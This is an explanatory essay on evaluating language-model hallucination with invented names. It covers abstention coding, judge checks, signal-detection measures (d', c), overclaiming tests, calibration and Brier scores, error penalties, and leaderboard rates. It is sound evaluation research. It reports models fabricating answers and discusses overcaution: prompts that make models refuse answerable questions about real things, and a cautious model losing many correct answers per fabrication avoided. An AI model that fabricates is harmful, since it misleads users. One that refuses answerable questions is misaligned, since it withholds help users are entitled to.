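
| Kind | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Admits that it does not know the name or cannot confirm it | "I have no information about this law." |
| Alternative | Assumes a mistake and describes something similar | "You may mean the Federal Seed Act of 1939." |
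| Context | Asks for more information | "Where did you see this law mentioned?" |
| Decompose | Guesses a meaning from the parts of the name | "It sounds like a law on lamp safety, but I can't date it." |
| Presume | Treats the thing as real but does not give the detail | "The act came into force in stages, so it has no single date." |

The hallucination rate counts all five as equally successful, although in "decompose" the model imputes a meaning and openly presents it as a guess, while in "presume" it accepts the invented law as real.

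A yes-or-no code also leaves out anything else an abstention contains, including false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found false claims in 11 of them (17.2 percent). With so few replies, the true share could be from about 10 to 28 percent. If 17 percent is typical, a model that abstains on 90 percent of invented names still makes a false claim in about 15 percent of its replies, on top of the 10 percent in which it fabricates an answer.

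Researchers disagree about how to score replies that express doubt but supply the content anyway. Dasu and colleagues count them as hallucinations. *HalluScore* (2026), a set of factual questions, counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact, and calls a hesitant wrong answer an "error". About 19 percent of the hallucinations in Dasu and colleagues' study contained a warning, so *HalluScore*'s rule would lower the study's overall hallucination rate from 54 to about 44 percent. Either rule is defensible, but rates based on different rules are not comparable.

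It is safer to record the parts of a reply separately and combine them later. The table shows this for the three replies about the invented "Delta Air train crash" and a fourth that a model might give.

| Reply | Treats the crash as real | Gives a place | Expresses doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | Yes | A little |
| Qwen 3 8B | No | No | Yes |
| "The crash has no recorded location" | Yes | No | No |

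A further column could record false claims about other things, such as Qwen's remark about Atlanta if it turned out to be wrong.

The scoring scheme also needs a code for models that stop without answering. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They used an automated pipeline to generate 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a fault, such as contradictory instructions, that should have made the agent decline or ask for clarification. Some agents stopped without explanation, which Liu and colleagues counted as a failure because it gives the user nothing to act on. Under this rule, Kimi K2.5 handled both tasks correctly in 33.5 percent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.1 percent. Counting silent stops as abstentions raises Kimi's score to 57.6 percent but Claude's only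 to 64.1 percent.

### Checking the judge

The replies to more than 60,000 names were too many to read by hand, so Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. To check it, they had four people classify 120 replies as abstaining or not. They then left out one person at a time and compared that person's classifications and the judge's with those of the other three. On average, the judge's classifications matched the others' at least as well as the left-out person's did on about 98 percent of replies, and the judge passed the test against all four people.

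This is good evidence that the judge can apply the two-way code to typical replies. It is weaker evidence about any one model, because the 120 replies covered many kinds of names and questions. The human coders were one of the researchers and three members of the same laboratory, who may share assumptions about what counts as abstaining. The check did not cover the five kinds of abstention.

Finer codes are harder to apply. Dasu and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 138 replies and found 94 percent agreement on whether a reply was a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. Some agreement would occur by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

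κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. With p_o = 0.942 and p_e = 0.334, kappa is 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the judge and the human labels agreed only 67 percent of the time on how the model had hallucinated, for example confidently or with a warning. The 94 percent figure may also be too high, because the researchers re-examined every disagreement with the judge before they settled the human labels.

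High agreement between raters doesn't show that a scoring rule suits the question. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) reports kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 for two people who applied HalluScore's rule to the replies of 17 models. Dasu and colleagues also found high agreement, using a rule that scores hesitant replies the opposite way.

A judge's mistakes matter most when fabrications are rare. Suppose a judge detects 93 percent of fabrications but also flags 5 percent of other replies. If the true fabrication rate is *t*, the judge will report

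r = 0.93t + 0.05(1 − t)

so t = (r − 0.05)/0.88. A reported rate of 54 percent then means a true rate of about 56 percent, and the mistakes hardly matter. A reported rate of 6 percent means a true rate of only about 1 percent, so most of the reported fabrications are the judge's mistakes.

Scoring mistakes can also create a false difference between two versions of a question. For example, telling a model to admit ignorance probably produces more hesitant replies, which are harder to classify. Researchers should therefore check the judge on replies to every version. They should also avoid telling the judge which names are invented, since it can decide whether a reply treats a name as real without that information. In PhantomBench, the judge's instructions stated that the term did not exist. Dasu and colleagues gave their judge a note on why each request was impossible, and the judge often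 labelled an answer a refusal when the model had run out of space and left it empty. They had to add a separate rule for empty answers.

### The overclaiming technique

Even if every answer is coded correctly, the false-alarm rate can't distinguish a model that recognizes unfamiliar names from one that rejects nearly everything. Psychologists had the same problem when they studied overclaiming. In 1972 Phillips and Clancy asked consumers how familiar they were with items that were all invented, and added up the claims. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) objected that using only invented items wastes information, because people who exaggerate would be expected to do so about real things too.

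Their questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, such as historical names, physical sciences and consumer products. Each category contains 12 real items and three invented ones. People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). If any rating above 0 counts as a claim to know the item, the 137 Canadian students in one study claimed to know 44 percent of the real items and 25 percent of the invented ones.

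Paulhus and colleagues scored each person on accuracy, which measures how well the person distinguishes real items from invented ones, and bias, which measures how readily the person claims to know items, real or invented. The raw false-alarm rate is a simpler measure of bias, but it often rises with the hit rate, so it partly reflects how much people report knowing.

Accuracy was associated with scores on an intelligence test, and bias mainly with narcissism and other measures of self-flattery, as we would expect if accuracy and bias measure different things. In a second study, the researchers warned a randomly chosen half of the students that some items did not exist. The warning reduced bias, but narcissistic students still overclaimed more than others.

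### Separating accuracy from caution

These scores come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make uncertain judgments about what they perceive. The hit rate *H* is the share of real names that a respondent treats as real, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of invented names that the respondent treats as real.

The usual version of the theory assumes that every name produces some amount of familiarity. The amounts for real and invented names form two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for real names higher on the scale. The respondent treats a name as real if its familiarity exceeds a threshold. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is called *d'*, and the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is called *c*. If the centers are at d'/2 and −d'/2, then

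z(H) = d'/2 − c

z(F) = −d'/2 − c

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *d'*, and adding them gives *c*:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A higher *d'* means the respondent is better at telling real names from invented ones. A positive *c* means the respondent is cautious, and a negative *c* means the respondent accepts names readily. Some studies use a different convention. Paulhus and colleagues reversed the sign of *c*, and Liu and colleagues treated abstaining as the positive response, so a positive *c* in their study means the respondent tends to act rather than abstain.

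Here are two imaginary models.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.28 | −0.84 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.25 | −2.05 | 2.31 | 0.90 |

Model B fabricates a tenth as often as Model A, mainly because it is more cautious. If Model A kept its *d'* of 2.12 but adopted Model B's threshold of 0.90, it would treat 2.5 percent of invented names and 56 percent of real ones as real. Caution therefore accounts for 17.5 of the 18 percentage points between their false-alarm rates. With 200 names of each kind, the difference of 0.18 in *d'* would be well within sampling error.

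A simpler measure is selectivity, or how much more often a model abstains on invented names than on real ones. Selectivity equals H − F, which is 70 points for Model A and 58 for Model B. The two measures therefore rank the models differently. Selectivity gives equal weight to an extra answer about a real name and an extra fabrication. Someone who uses a model to check drug names might reasonably prefer Model B, because a fabrication could do more harm than a refusal.

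Jung and Gonen compared eight models in this way, and many were clearly selective. But the three that abstained most on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) resemble Model B, because they also tended to abstain more on common real names.

Abstaining on a real name is sometimes the right response, though. If someone asks where a branch of science "took place", a model may sensibly reply that a branch of science has no location. Researchers who want to measure overcaution should therefore ask only questions that have an answer.

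Accuracy and caution also vary separately in real models. Liu and colleagues found similar *d'* values for GPT-5.5 (1.78) and Claude Opus 4.7 (1.73), but GPT-5.5 leaned toward acting (c = 0.47) while Opus 4.7 was almost neutral (c = 0.01). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other often used it when it shouldn't have.

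Changing the prompt can move the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) states this result in its title. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI. Telling them that 80 percent rather than 20 percent of the texts were AI-written moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward answering "AI". In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer at either percentage. *d'* changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A value of *c* therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, not the model in general.

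A strict instruction can also help one model and harm another. Liu and colleagues told agents to check each request and to refuse or ask for clarification if anything was wrong. Without the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash abstained too rarely. With it, the share of pairs the model handled correctly rose from 40.1 to 62.9 percent. Its *d'* also rose, from 1.49 to 1.90, so the instruction did more than make it cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 became so cautious that its share of correctly handled pairs fell from 59.1 to 51.2 percent, while its *d'* hardly changed.

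Dong and colleagues warn that *c* also depends on a test's mix of examples, so values from different tests are not comparable. A preference for the word "no" can look like caution too. When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions, they found that this preference explained nearly all of the apparent caution in four of 16 models. The other 12 remained cautious without it.

### Giving the questionnaire to GPT

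Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 a set of psychological tests several times. One was the overclaiming questionnaire, which Speed thought might reveal the model's tendency to provide false information. GPT-3.5 got a perfect score twice, and Speed dropped the questionnaire because it clearly would not detect hallucinations.

GPT-3.5 may still fabricate sometimes despite its perfect scores, because the full questionnaire has only 30 invented items. A model that accepts 9 percent of such items would have about a 6 percent chance of rejecting all 30, and repeating the same items does little to rule out that possibility. The questionnaire also asks how familiar an item is, without assuming that it exists. The models tested in PhantomBench did better on neutral questions of this kind than on questions about what an invented thing means.

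The questionnaire may have been in GPT-3.5's training data. Speed thought this unlikely to be a major problem because many of the tests were hard to find. But *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o identified the personality test that an item came from and the trait it measured. The example involved a later model and a different test, so it shows only that a model can recognize test items in this way.

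The formula also fails for perfect scores, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Researchers often add half a response to each count and one to each total, so zero false alarms out of 30 becomes 0.5/31. This gives a finite *d'*, but its size depends mostly on how many items the test had, so using harder items is a better remedy.

*Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) discusses tests that apply the same idea to vocabulary, where the taker has to accept real words and reject made-up ones. A program can generate new words for each test, so leaked answers are less of a problem. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) likewise recommends asking about fictitious entities. It also recommends measuring how often the model fails to answer questions about real ones, because prompts meant to prevent hallucination can make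 it decline too often.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) varied the difficulty by giving a model three kinds of wrong answer to each of 1,929 trivia questions: a plausible one, a clearly wrong one on the same topic, and one from an unrelated field. It then calculated *d'* and *c* for each kind. An overclaiming test could similarly grade its invented names by plausibility, because a model with a perfect score on obvious inventions might still make mistakes on convincing ones.

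### Crossing the conditions

A full test needs matched sets of invented, obscure real and well-known real names. It also needs to vary the question's wording, filter and direction. The table shows the four basic questions for the Federal Lantern Act.

| Wording | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Is the Federal Lantern Act a real law?" | "Is the Federal Lantern Act a made-up law?" |
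| Presupposes the law | "Did the Federal Lantern Act take effect before 1950?" | "Did the Federal Lantern Act take effect in 1950 or later?" |

Researchers would ask each question with and without "If you do not know, say so". This gives eight versions for each name, or 24 conditions across the three kinds of name. With 200 names of each kind, asking every version once takes 4,800 questions per model, each in a separate conversation. About half the real laws should have taken effect before 1950, so that "yes" is the right answer for only about half of them.

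A yes/no question doesn't show what a model would invent, and a model that guesses on the question about 1950 will be right half the time. Researchers should therefore also ask "In what year did Congress pass the Federal Lantern Act?", with and without the filter, which adds six conditions. For a real law, they should record separately whether the model answers and whether it is right. If a model gives the wrong year for the Federal Seed Act, it has treated the law as real but answered incorrectly.

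Testing every combination of conditions can reveal effects that changing one condition at a time would miss. Suppose a model treats 5 percent of invented laws as real when the question is neutral and 60 percent when the question presupposes that the law exists. Suppose also that adding the filter lowers these rates to 4 and 15 percent. A researcher who tried the filter only on the neutral question would conclude that it was nearly useless.

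Comparing the results for well-known and obscure laws shows how much *d'* depends on the choice of real names. Both calculations use the same false-alarm rate from the invented laws, so *d'* is higher for well-known laws by exactly z(H for well-known laws) − z(H for obscure laws). A large gap means that the model handles famous laws well but often treats obscure real ones as if they were invented.

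People could answer questions about the same names, but anyone who saw all eight versions would notice the trick. Each respondent should therefore see each name in only one randomly assigned version. Asking each person about several invented laws, rather than just one, would also show whether a few people answer everything or many people answer occasionally.

### Repeated answers and sample size

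It is cheap to ask a model the same question many times, but answers about the same name tend to resemble each other. Suppose researchers ask about 200 invented names ten times each, and any two answers about the same name have a correlation ρ of 0.5. If each answer has variance σ², the average of *m* answers about one name has variance

σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m

If the answers were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor in brackets is 5.5, so the 2,000 answers carry as much information as about 364 independent answers (2,000/5.5). If the fabrication rate is 20 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4.1 percentage points. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give a margin of 1.8 points.

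Asking about the same names more often soon adds little information. With ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of answers about each of the 200 names would be equivalent to only 200/0.5 = 400 independent answers, which the researchers could get by asking once about each of 400 different names. If the model always repeats itself, as it normally does at temperature zero, ρ is 1 and the 2,000 answers are equivalent to 200 independent ones.

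Dasu and colleagues found that the individual request explained 34 percent of the variation in outcomes, while the model explained only 15 percent. Of the 270 impossible requests, 33 fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. The researchers therefore calculated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of requests, keeping all the replies to each request together. Their 34 percent describes how alike different models' replies to the same request were, so it does not estimate ρ for one model's repeated answers, which could be more alike.

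Different names can also resemble each other. PhantomBench's program uses each naming pattern, such as "Battle for", about 20 times. If a model tends to treat invented battles as real, all the names with that pattern will raise its false-alarm rate together. Researchers should use many patterns and keep names with the same pattern together when they draw random samples.

An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the fabrication rate from 20 to 10 percent requires about 200 independent names in each of two groups. Asking both versions about the same names usually requires fewer. Repeated answers can still show whether a model's fabrications are consistent. Researchers should use the same temperature throughout, because *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that changing it altered both accuracy and caution.

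### Matching results to conclusions

The table lists patterns that such a test could produce. None of them measures how sure a model is, which requires separate confidence scores.

| Result | Conclusion it allows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts invented names even when the question is neutral, but rejects them as "made-up" no more often than real ones | It does not distinguish these invented names from real ones | Whether the names resemble real things too closely |
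| It rejects invented names when the question is neutral but supplies details when the question presupposes them | It can reject the names but goes along with the question | Why it goes along |
| It answers "no" to both "Is it real?" and "Is it made-up?" | It leans toward "no" | Whether it recognizes the names at all |
| The filter removes fabrications but few correct answers about real laws | The filter works, at least with this wording | Whether it works for other kinds of names |
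| The filter reduces answers about invented and real laws, and *d'* stays the same | The filter makes the model more cautious but no better at telling the names apart | Whether the lost answers were knowledge or lucky guesses |
| It abstains on invented and obscure laws but answers about well-known ones | It responds to unfamiliarity | Whether it can tell that something does not exist |
| It abstains often on all three kinds of law | It is generally reluctant to answer | How much it knows |
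| It makes no mistakes on any names | The test is too easy to measure its limits | Whether harder or newer names would fool it |
| Its fabrication rate differs greatly between naming patterns | The rate depends on how the researchers made the names | What the rate would be for names that users actually ask about |

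## What fabricated answers show about calibration

A fabricated answer doesn't show how confident the model was. To judge calibration, researchers also need to measure the model's confidence and compare it with how often the model is right.

### Stated confidence and the Brier score

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration using the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the forecaster's average predicted chance of rain should match the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter standard requires this match at every level of confidence, so it should rain on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast.

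The table applies this standard to an imaginary model that answers 1,000 questions of fact and says how confident it is in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 80% | 300 | 216 | 72% |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% |

The model is well calibrated at 60 percent confidence but overconfident at 95 percent. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers, is 10.1 percentage points.

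The Brier score, which also comes from weather forecasting, judges each answer separately. If *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the average of

(p − y)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. In a row of the table with accuracy *a*, the average score is (p − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term measures miscalibration, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if p equaled a. The imaginary model scores 0.202. If it had stated its true accuracy in each row, it would have scored 0.189.

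A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. If half the names on a list are real, a model that assigns every name a 50 percent chance of being real is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell the real names from the invented ones. The Brier score reveals this weakness because it also rewards a model for assigning high probabilities to real names and low probabilities to invented ones.

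Calibration doesn't apply to most of the survey answers, because people who oppose an invented act haven't made a factual error. It would apply if the interviewer asked how sure they were that the act existed.

### Why invented names alone are not enough

Suppose researchers ask a model how likely it is that each of 200 invented laws exists. None does, so *y* is always 0 and the Brier score is the average of *p*². A model that assigns 0 percent every time gets a perfect score, even if it would also assign 0 percent to a real law such as the Federal Reserve Act. It also meets Dawid's standard, since none of the laws to which it assigned 0 percent exists.

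Such a test also penalizes reasonable uncertainty. Suppose one in ten of the unfamiliar laws that users mention is real. A well-calibrated model should then give such a law a 10 percent chance of existing. But if researchers test the model only on invented laws, its estimate will look too high.

Confidence in details is no easier to assess. Any year a model gives for an invented law is wrong, so its accuracy on these questions is zero at every level of confidence. A model that is 95 percent confident in a fabricated year has made a bad mistake, but even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong about 5 percent of the time at that level. Researchers need to check the model's other answers at 95 percent confidence, including those about real laws, to find out whether it makes such mistakes too often.

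Researchers can, however, use a list of invented names to find contradictions in a model's answers. Congress can have passed the Federal Lantern Act in 1912 only if the act exists, so the probability that it exists must be at least as high as the probability that Congress passed it in 1912. If a model gives the law a 30 percent chance of existing and an 80 percent chance of having passed in 1912, its answers are inconsistent whether or not the law exists. The researcher has to ask for the probability "that Congress passed a law of this name in 1912", because a model asked only how sure it is of the year may answer as if the law exists.

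### Mixing real and invented names

Adding real names to the test makes denying every name a bad strategy. If half the names are real, a model that always outputs "0 percent" gets a Brier score of 0.5, twice that of a model that always outputs "50 percent" (lower is better).

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a mixed set in which each invented thing had a real counterpart of the same type, such as a mineral or a river. The researchers looked at the probabilities a model gave to the words "real" and "fictional" and calculated

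p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

Before any extra training, the model assigned an average probability of 0.946 that real things were real and 0.008 that invented things were. Its overall average of 0.477 is close to the true share of real things, which is one half. The model therefore roughly meets the minimum requirement for a forecaster, which is that its average forecast matches the true share.

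These averages don't establish whether the model meets the stricter one. It may have given every real thing a probability of about 0.95, or it may have given nearly all of them 1 and a few of them 0. Depending on how the probabilities were spread, the Brier score could be anywhere from about 0.0015 to 0.031. Any score in that range is excellent, so the model clearly distinguished these real things from these invented ones. But if it gave a few real things a probability near 0, it was very overconfident about those.

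The same study trained models on documents that presented invented things as real. This reduced the gap between the two averages from 0.938 to 0.620. The average for real things was still at least 0.946, so the average for invented things must have risen to about a third. Reporting both averages matters because the gap would also have shrunk if the average for real things had fallen.

Nutter and colleagues used a similar measure and found gaps of 87.4 percentage points between real and made-up names for Qwen3-14B and 78.0 for Llama-3.3-70B. They had already removed the names that the unmodified models misjudged, so their list cannot test those models' calibration. They also estimated belief with a probe of the model's internal activity, which on Qwen3-14B gave made-up names an average probability of 45 percent of being real. The model's word probabilities had put a sample of such names at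 about 6 percent. Qwen3-14B can therefore look nearly undecided or quite sure that made-up names are not real, depending on how researchers measure its confidence.

Neither study asked a model to state a percentage, which is what a user would see. Word probabilities can also change during training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

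A researcher who wants stated probabilities could ask, "What is the probability, in percent, that Congress ever passed a law called the Federal Lantern Act?" The model should also know what share of the names is invented, because the right answer depends on it. Suppose a name is so unfamiliar that the model finds this little familiarity 50 times as often among invented names as among real ones. If half of all names are invented, the chance that this one is real is 1/51, or about 2 percent. If only 1 percent are invented, the chance is

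0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 50) = 0.66

Ordinary users mostly ask about real things, so a model that has adapted to them could look badly overconfident on a test in which half the names are invented.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers trace such answers to two stages of training.

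A model learns to predict text in pretraining, but it can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people, unless it has seen them. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a standard estimate of the chance that the next fact will not be in the sample. Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper extends their result to models that can say "I don't know". If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

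In this proof, "calibrated" means only that the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability are, taken together, as common in its own output as in the training text. Pretraining encourages this because if the model gave these texts too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions.

The result matters for tests with invented names because it means a well-calibrated model can fabricate answers. Giving each of 365 dates an equal probability is reasonable for an unknown birthday, but any single date the model writes will almost certainly be wrong. Its mistake is to write the date without expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues do not think such mistakes are inevitable. A system that answered a fixed list of questions and responded "I don't know" to all others would never fabricate, though it would be very bad at predicting text.

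Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* if it answers and zero if it abstains, so answering gives the better expected score even when *p* is 1/365. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined used this kind of grading, and the other gave "I don't know" only partial credit.

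They propose subtracting points for errors. If each wrong answer costs λ points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)λ

This is above zero only if p > λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, we set λ/(1 + λ) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

λ = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. The paper gives the penalty for 75 percent as 2 points, but that corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

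Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. Researchers can then infer something about a model's confidence from whether it answers, without asking for a percentage. For example, they could ask for the year of the Federal Lantern Act in several separate conversations, raising *t* from 0 to 0.9. At a threshold of 0, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so giving a year is the best strategy even for a model that assigns a low probability to the law's existence. If the model still gives a year at 0.9, it is either acting as though it were more than 90 percent sure or ignoring the penalty. Researchers could distinguish the two by also asking about real laws, because a model that ignores the penalty will answer just as many of those questions at every threshold.

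The derivation is sound, but it shows only which strategy is best for a given test. Whether tests graded right or wrong cause models to fabricate answers depends on how much developers train models to do well on them, which the paper does not measure.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a scoring system with a penalty for errors in AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. It also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

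incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate is therefore the share of questions a model gets wrong out of all those it does not answer correctly. In autumn 2026 it was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google's models guessed far less often, with rates of 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort.

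GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 percent is the share of questions it answered wrongly rather than declined, out of those it did not answer correctly, not out of all questions. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the number of questions it answered correctly. Each model's rate is based on a different set of questions, because the models miss different ones. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

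We can work out how many answers were wrong from the company's net score. This appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50 percent. If *a* is the share of right answers and *h* is the hallucination rate, the net score is a − h(1 − a). We can solve this for *a* using the net scores of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. The table shows approximate results per 100 questions under three possible penalties.

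| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65 | 59 |
| Wrong answers | 17 | 5 |
| Score with no penalty | 65 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 48 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −91 | 18 |

Ordinary grading would put Opus ahead, but a penalty of even one point per wrong answer puts Carbon ahead. The last row is probably unfair to Opus, which might have answered fewer questions if the instructions had announced a penalty of 9. But the table illustrates Kalai and colleagues' complaint well, because a ranking based only on right answers doesn't reflect that Opus gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

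The large differences between companies also limit how much this explanation can account for. Developers of leading models face much the same public tests, yet their models' rates ranged from 4 to 59 percent. Right-or-wrong grading may encourage guessing, but it evidently does not force developers to release models that guess often.

None of these figures measures calibration, because the test does not record the models' confidence. About 79 percent of Opus's attempted answers were right. If its confidence had averaged 79 percent, it would have met the minimum requirement for a forecaster despite its hallucination rate of 50 percent. The figures also are not false-alarm rates for invented names, because the questions concern real facts.

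### From invented names to obscure real ones

Asking a model about the fictitious Federal Lantern Act is useful mainly if its answers help predict how it handles obscure real laws.

Sturgis and Smith make the same kind of inference from fictitious bills to obscure real ones. Their argument is convincing when respondents know nothing about the real bill, but less so when they have seen a headline about it, because their answers may then rest partly on real information.

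For language models, the main evidence is the correlation of 0.755 that Jung and Gonen found between abstention on invented names and on rare real names. Squared, this correlation means that the two measures share about 57 percent of their variation, compared with about 10 percent for invented and common real names. The 64 combinations of model, question type and name type are not independent, because each model appears eight times, but the same is true of the comparison with common names. The ways in which most models abstained, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting a similar name, were also similar for invented and rare names but noticeably different for common ones.

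A correlation between two rates doesn't show whether they are equal. If three models abstain on 60, 75 and 90 percent of questions about invented names but on only 30, 45 and 60 percent of questions about rare ones, the correlation is 1, yet every model's answer rate is 30 percentage points higher for the rare names.

Dongyang Fan and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a separate experiment for *HalluHard*. They wrote 350 short questions, some of them about artworks and research papers that were either invented or real but obscure. The real artworks came from little-known artists in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Questions about real and invented items used the same templates. For example, "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar is real, while "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" and its artist, Aisha K. Belmonte, are invented. Models tended to abstain on the invented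 works but fabricate answers about the obscure real ones.

Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real title often leaves some trace in the training text, while an invented one leaves no consistent trace. A faint trace gives the model a small chance of being right, and right-or-wrong grading rewards it for guessing. This explanation also fits the experiments on internal signals for known names, since slight familiarity might be enough to stop a model from declining to answer, but they did not test it directly.

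The two studies are compatible. Jung and Gonen showed that models and questions with more abstention on invented names also tend to have more abstention on rare ones. Fan and colleagues showed that the level of abstention can differ between invented subjects and obscure real ones. If both findings hold, a test with invented names would rank models roughly correctly but make all of them look safer than they are on obscure real subjects. The studies also used different materials. A paper with 40 citations could easily have more than the 15 matches that Jung and Gonen allowed for a rare name. Most of Jung and Gonen's models were small, whereas Fan and colleagues tested leading models from late 2025.

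Studies disagree somewhat on how far invented names can replace rare ones. Jung and Gonen call invented names a proxy, but if Fan and colleagues are right that faint traces of a name lead models to guess, the proxy lacks what causes the guessing. Reasoning may also affect the two kinds of name differently. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning, especially on obscure real items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. A developer who measured such a change only on invented names could misjudge its size.

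Tests with invented names also miss errors about things that a model correctly recognizes as real. In the main part of *HalluHard*, models had to cite sources for their claims about research. In 28.1 percent of cases, GPT-5.2 with reasoning cited a source that did not exist or did not match its description, and in 73.8 percent the source did not support the claim. Web search cut the first rate to 6.4 percent but the second only to 51.6 percent. A model could therefore learn to reject nearly every invented paper and still misreport what real papers say.

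The survey evidence against the inference is weaker. Bishop and colleagues found in 1986 that willingness to admit ignorance had little to do with answering on fictitious issues, which suggests that someone who takes a side on an invented act doesn't necessarily bluff about everything. But their measure was weak, and Sturgis and Smith's argument doesn't depend on a general tendency to bluff. It requires only that people respond to an unknown real bill as they do to an invented one, which may be true even if different people bluff on different subjects.

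### Ten thousand questions

Nonexistent things rarely come up in ordinary use, which also affects what a false-alarm rate means in practice. Of the two imaginary models discussed earlier, Model A has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, while the more cautious Model B has rates of 60 and 2 percent. Suppose users ask each model 10,000 questions, 1 percent of them about things that do not exist.

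| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications about the 100 nonexistent things | 20 | 2 |
| Refusals about the 9,900 real things | 990 | 3,960 |
| Share of all refusals that concern nonexistent things | 7.5% | 2.4% |

Model B fabricates 18 fewer answers than Model A but refuses 2,970 more questions about real things. If Model A would have answered all of those correctly, Model B loses 165 correct answers for each fabrication it prevents. On a test with equal numbers of real and invented names, it would lose only 1.7. Such a test is a good way to measure the two rates, but it greatly understates how many correct answers Model B would lose per fabrication prevented in actual use.

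The table also shows that a model's refusal is poor evidence that something does not exist. More than nine in ten of each model's refusals concern real things, so a user who is told "I don't know of this law" should check elsewhere before concluding that it doesn't exist.

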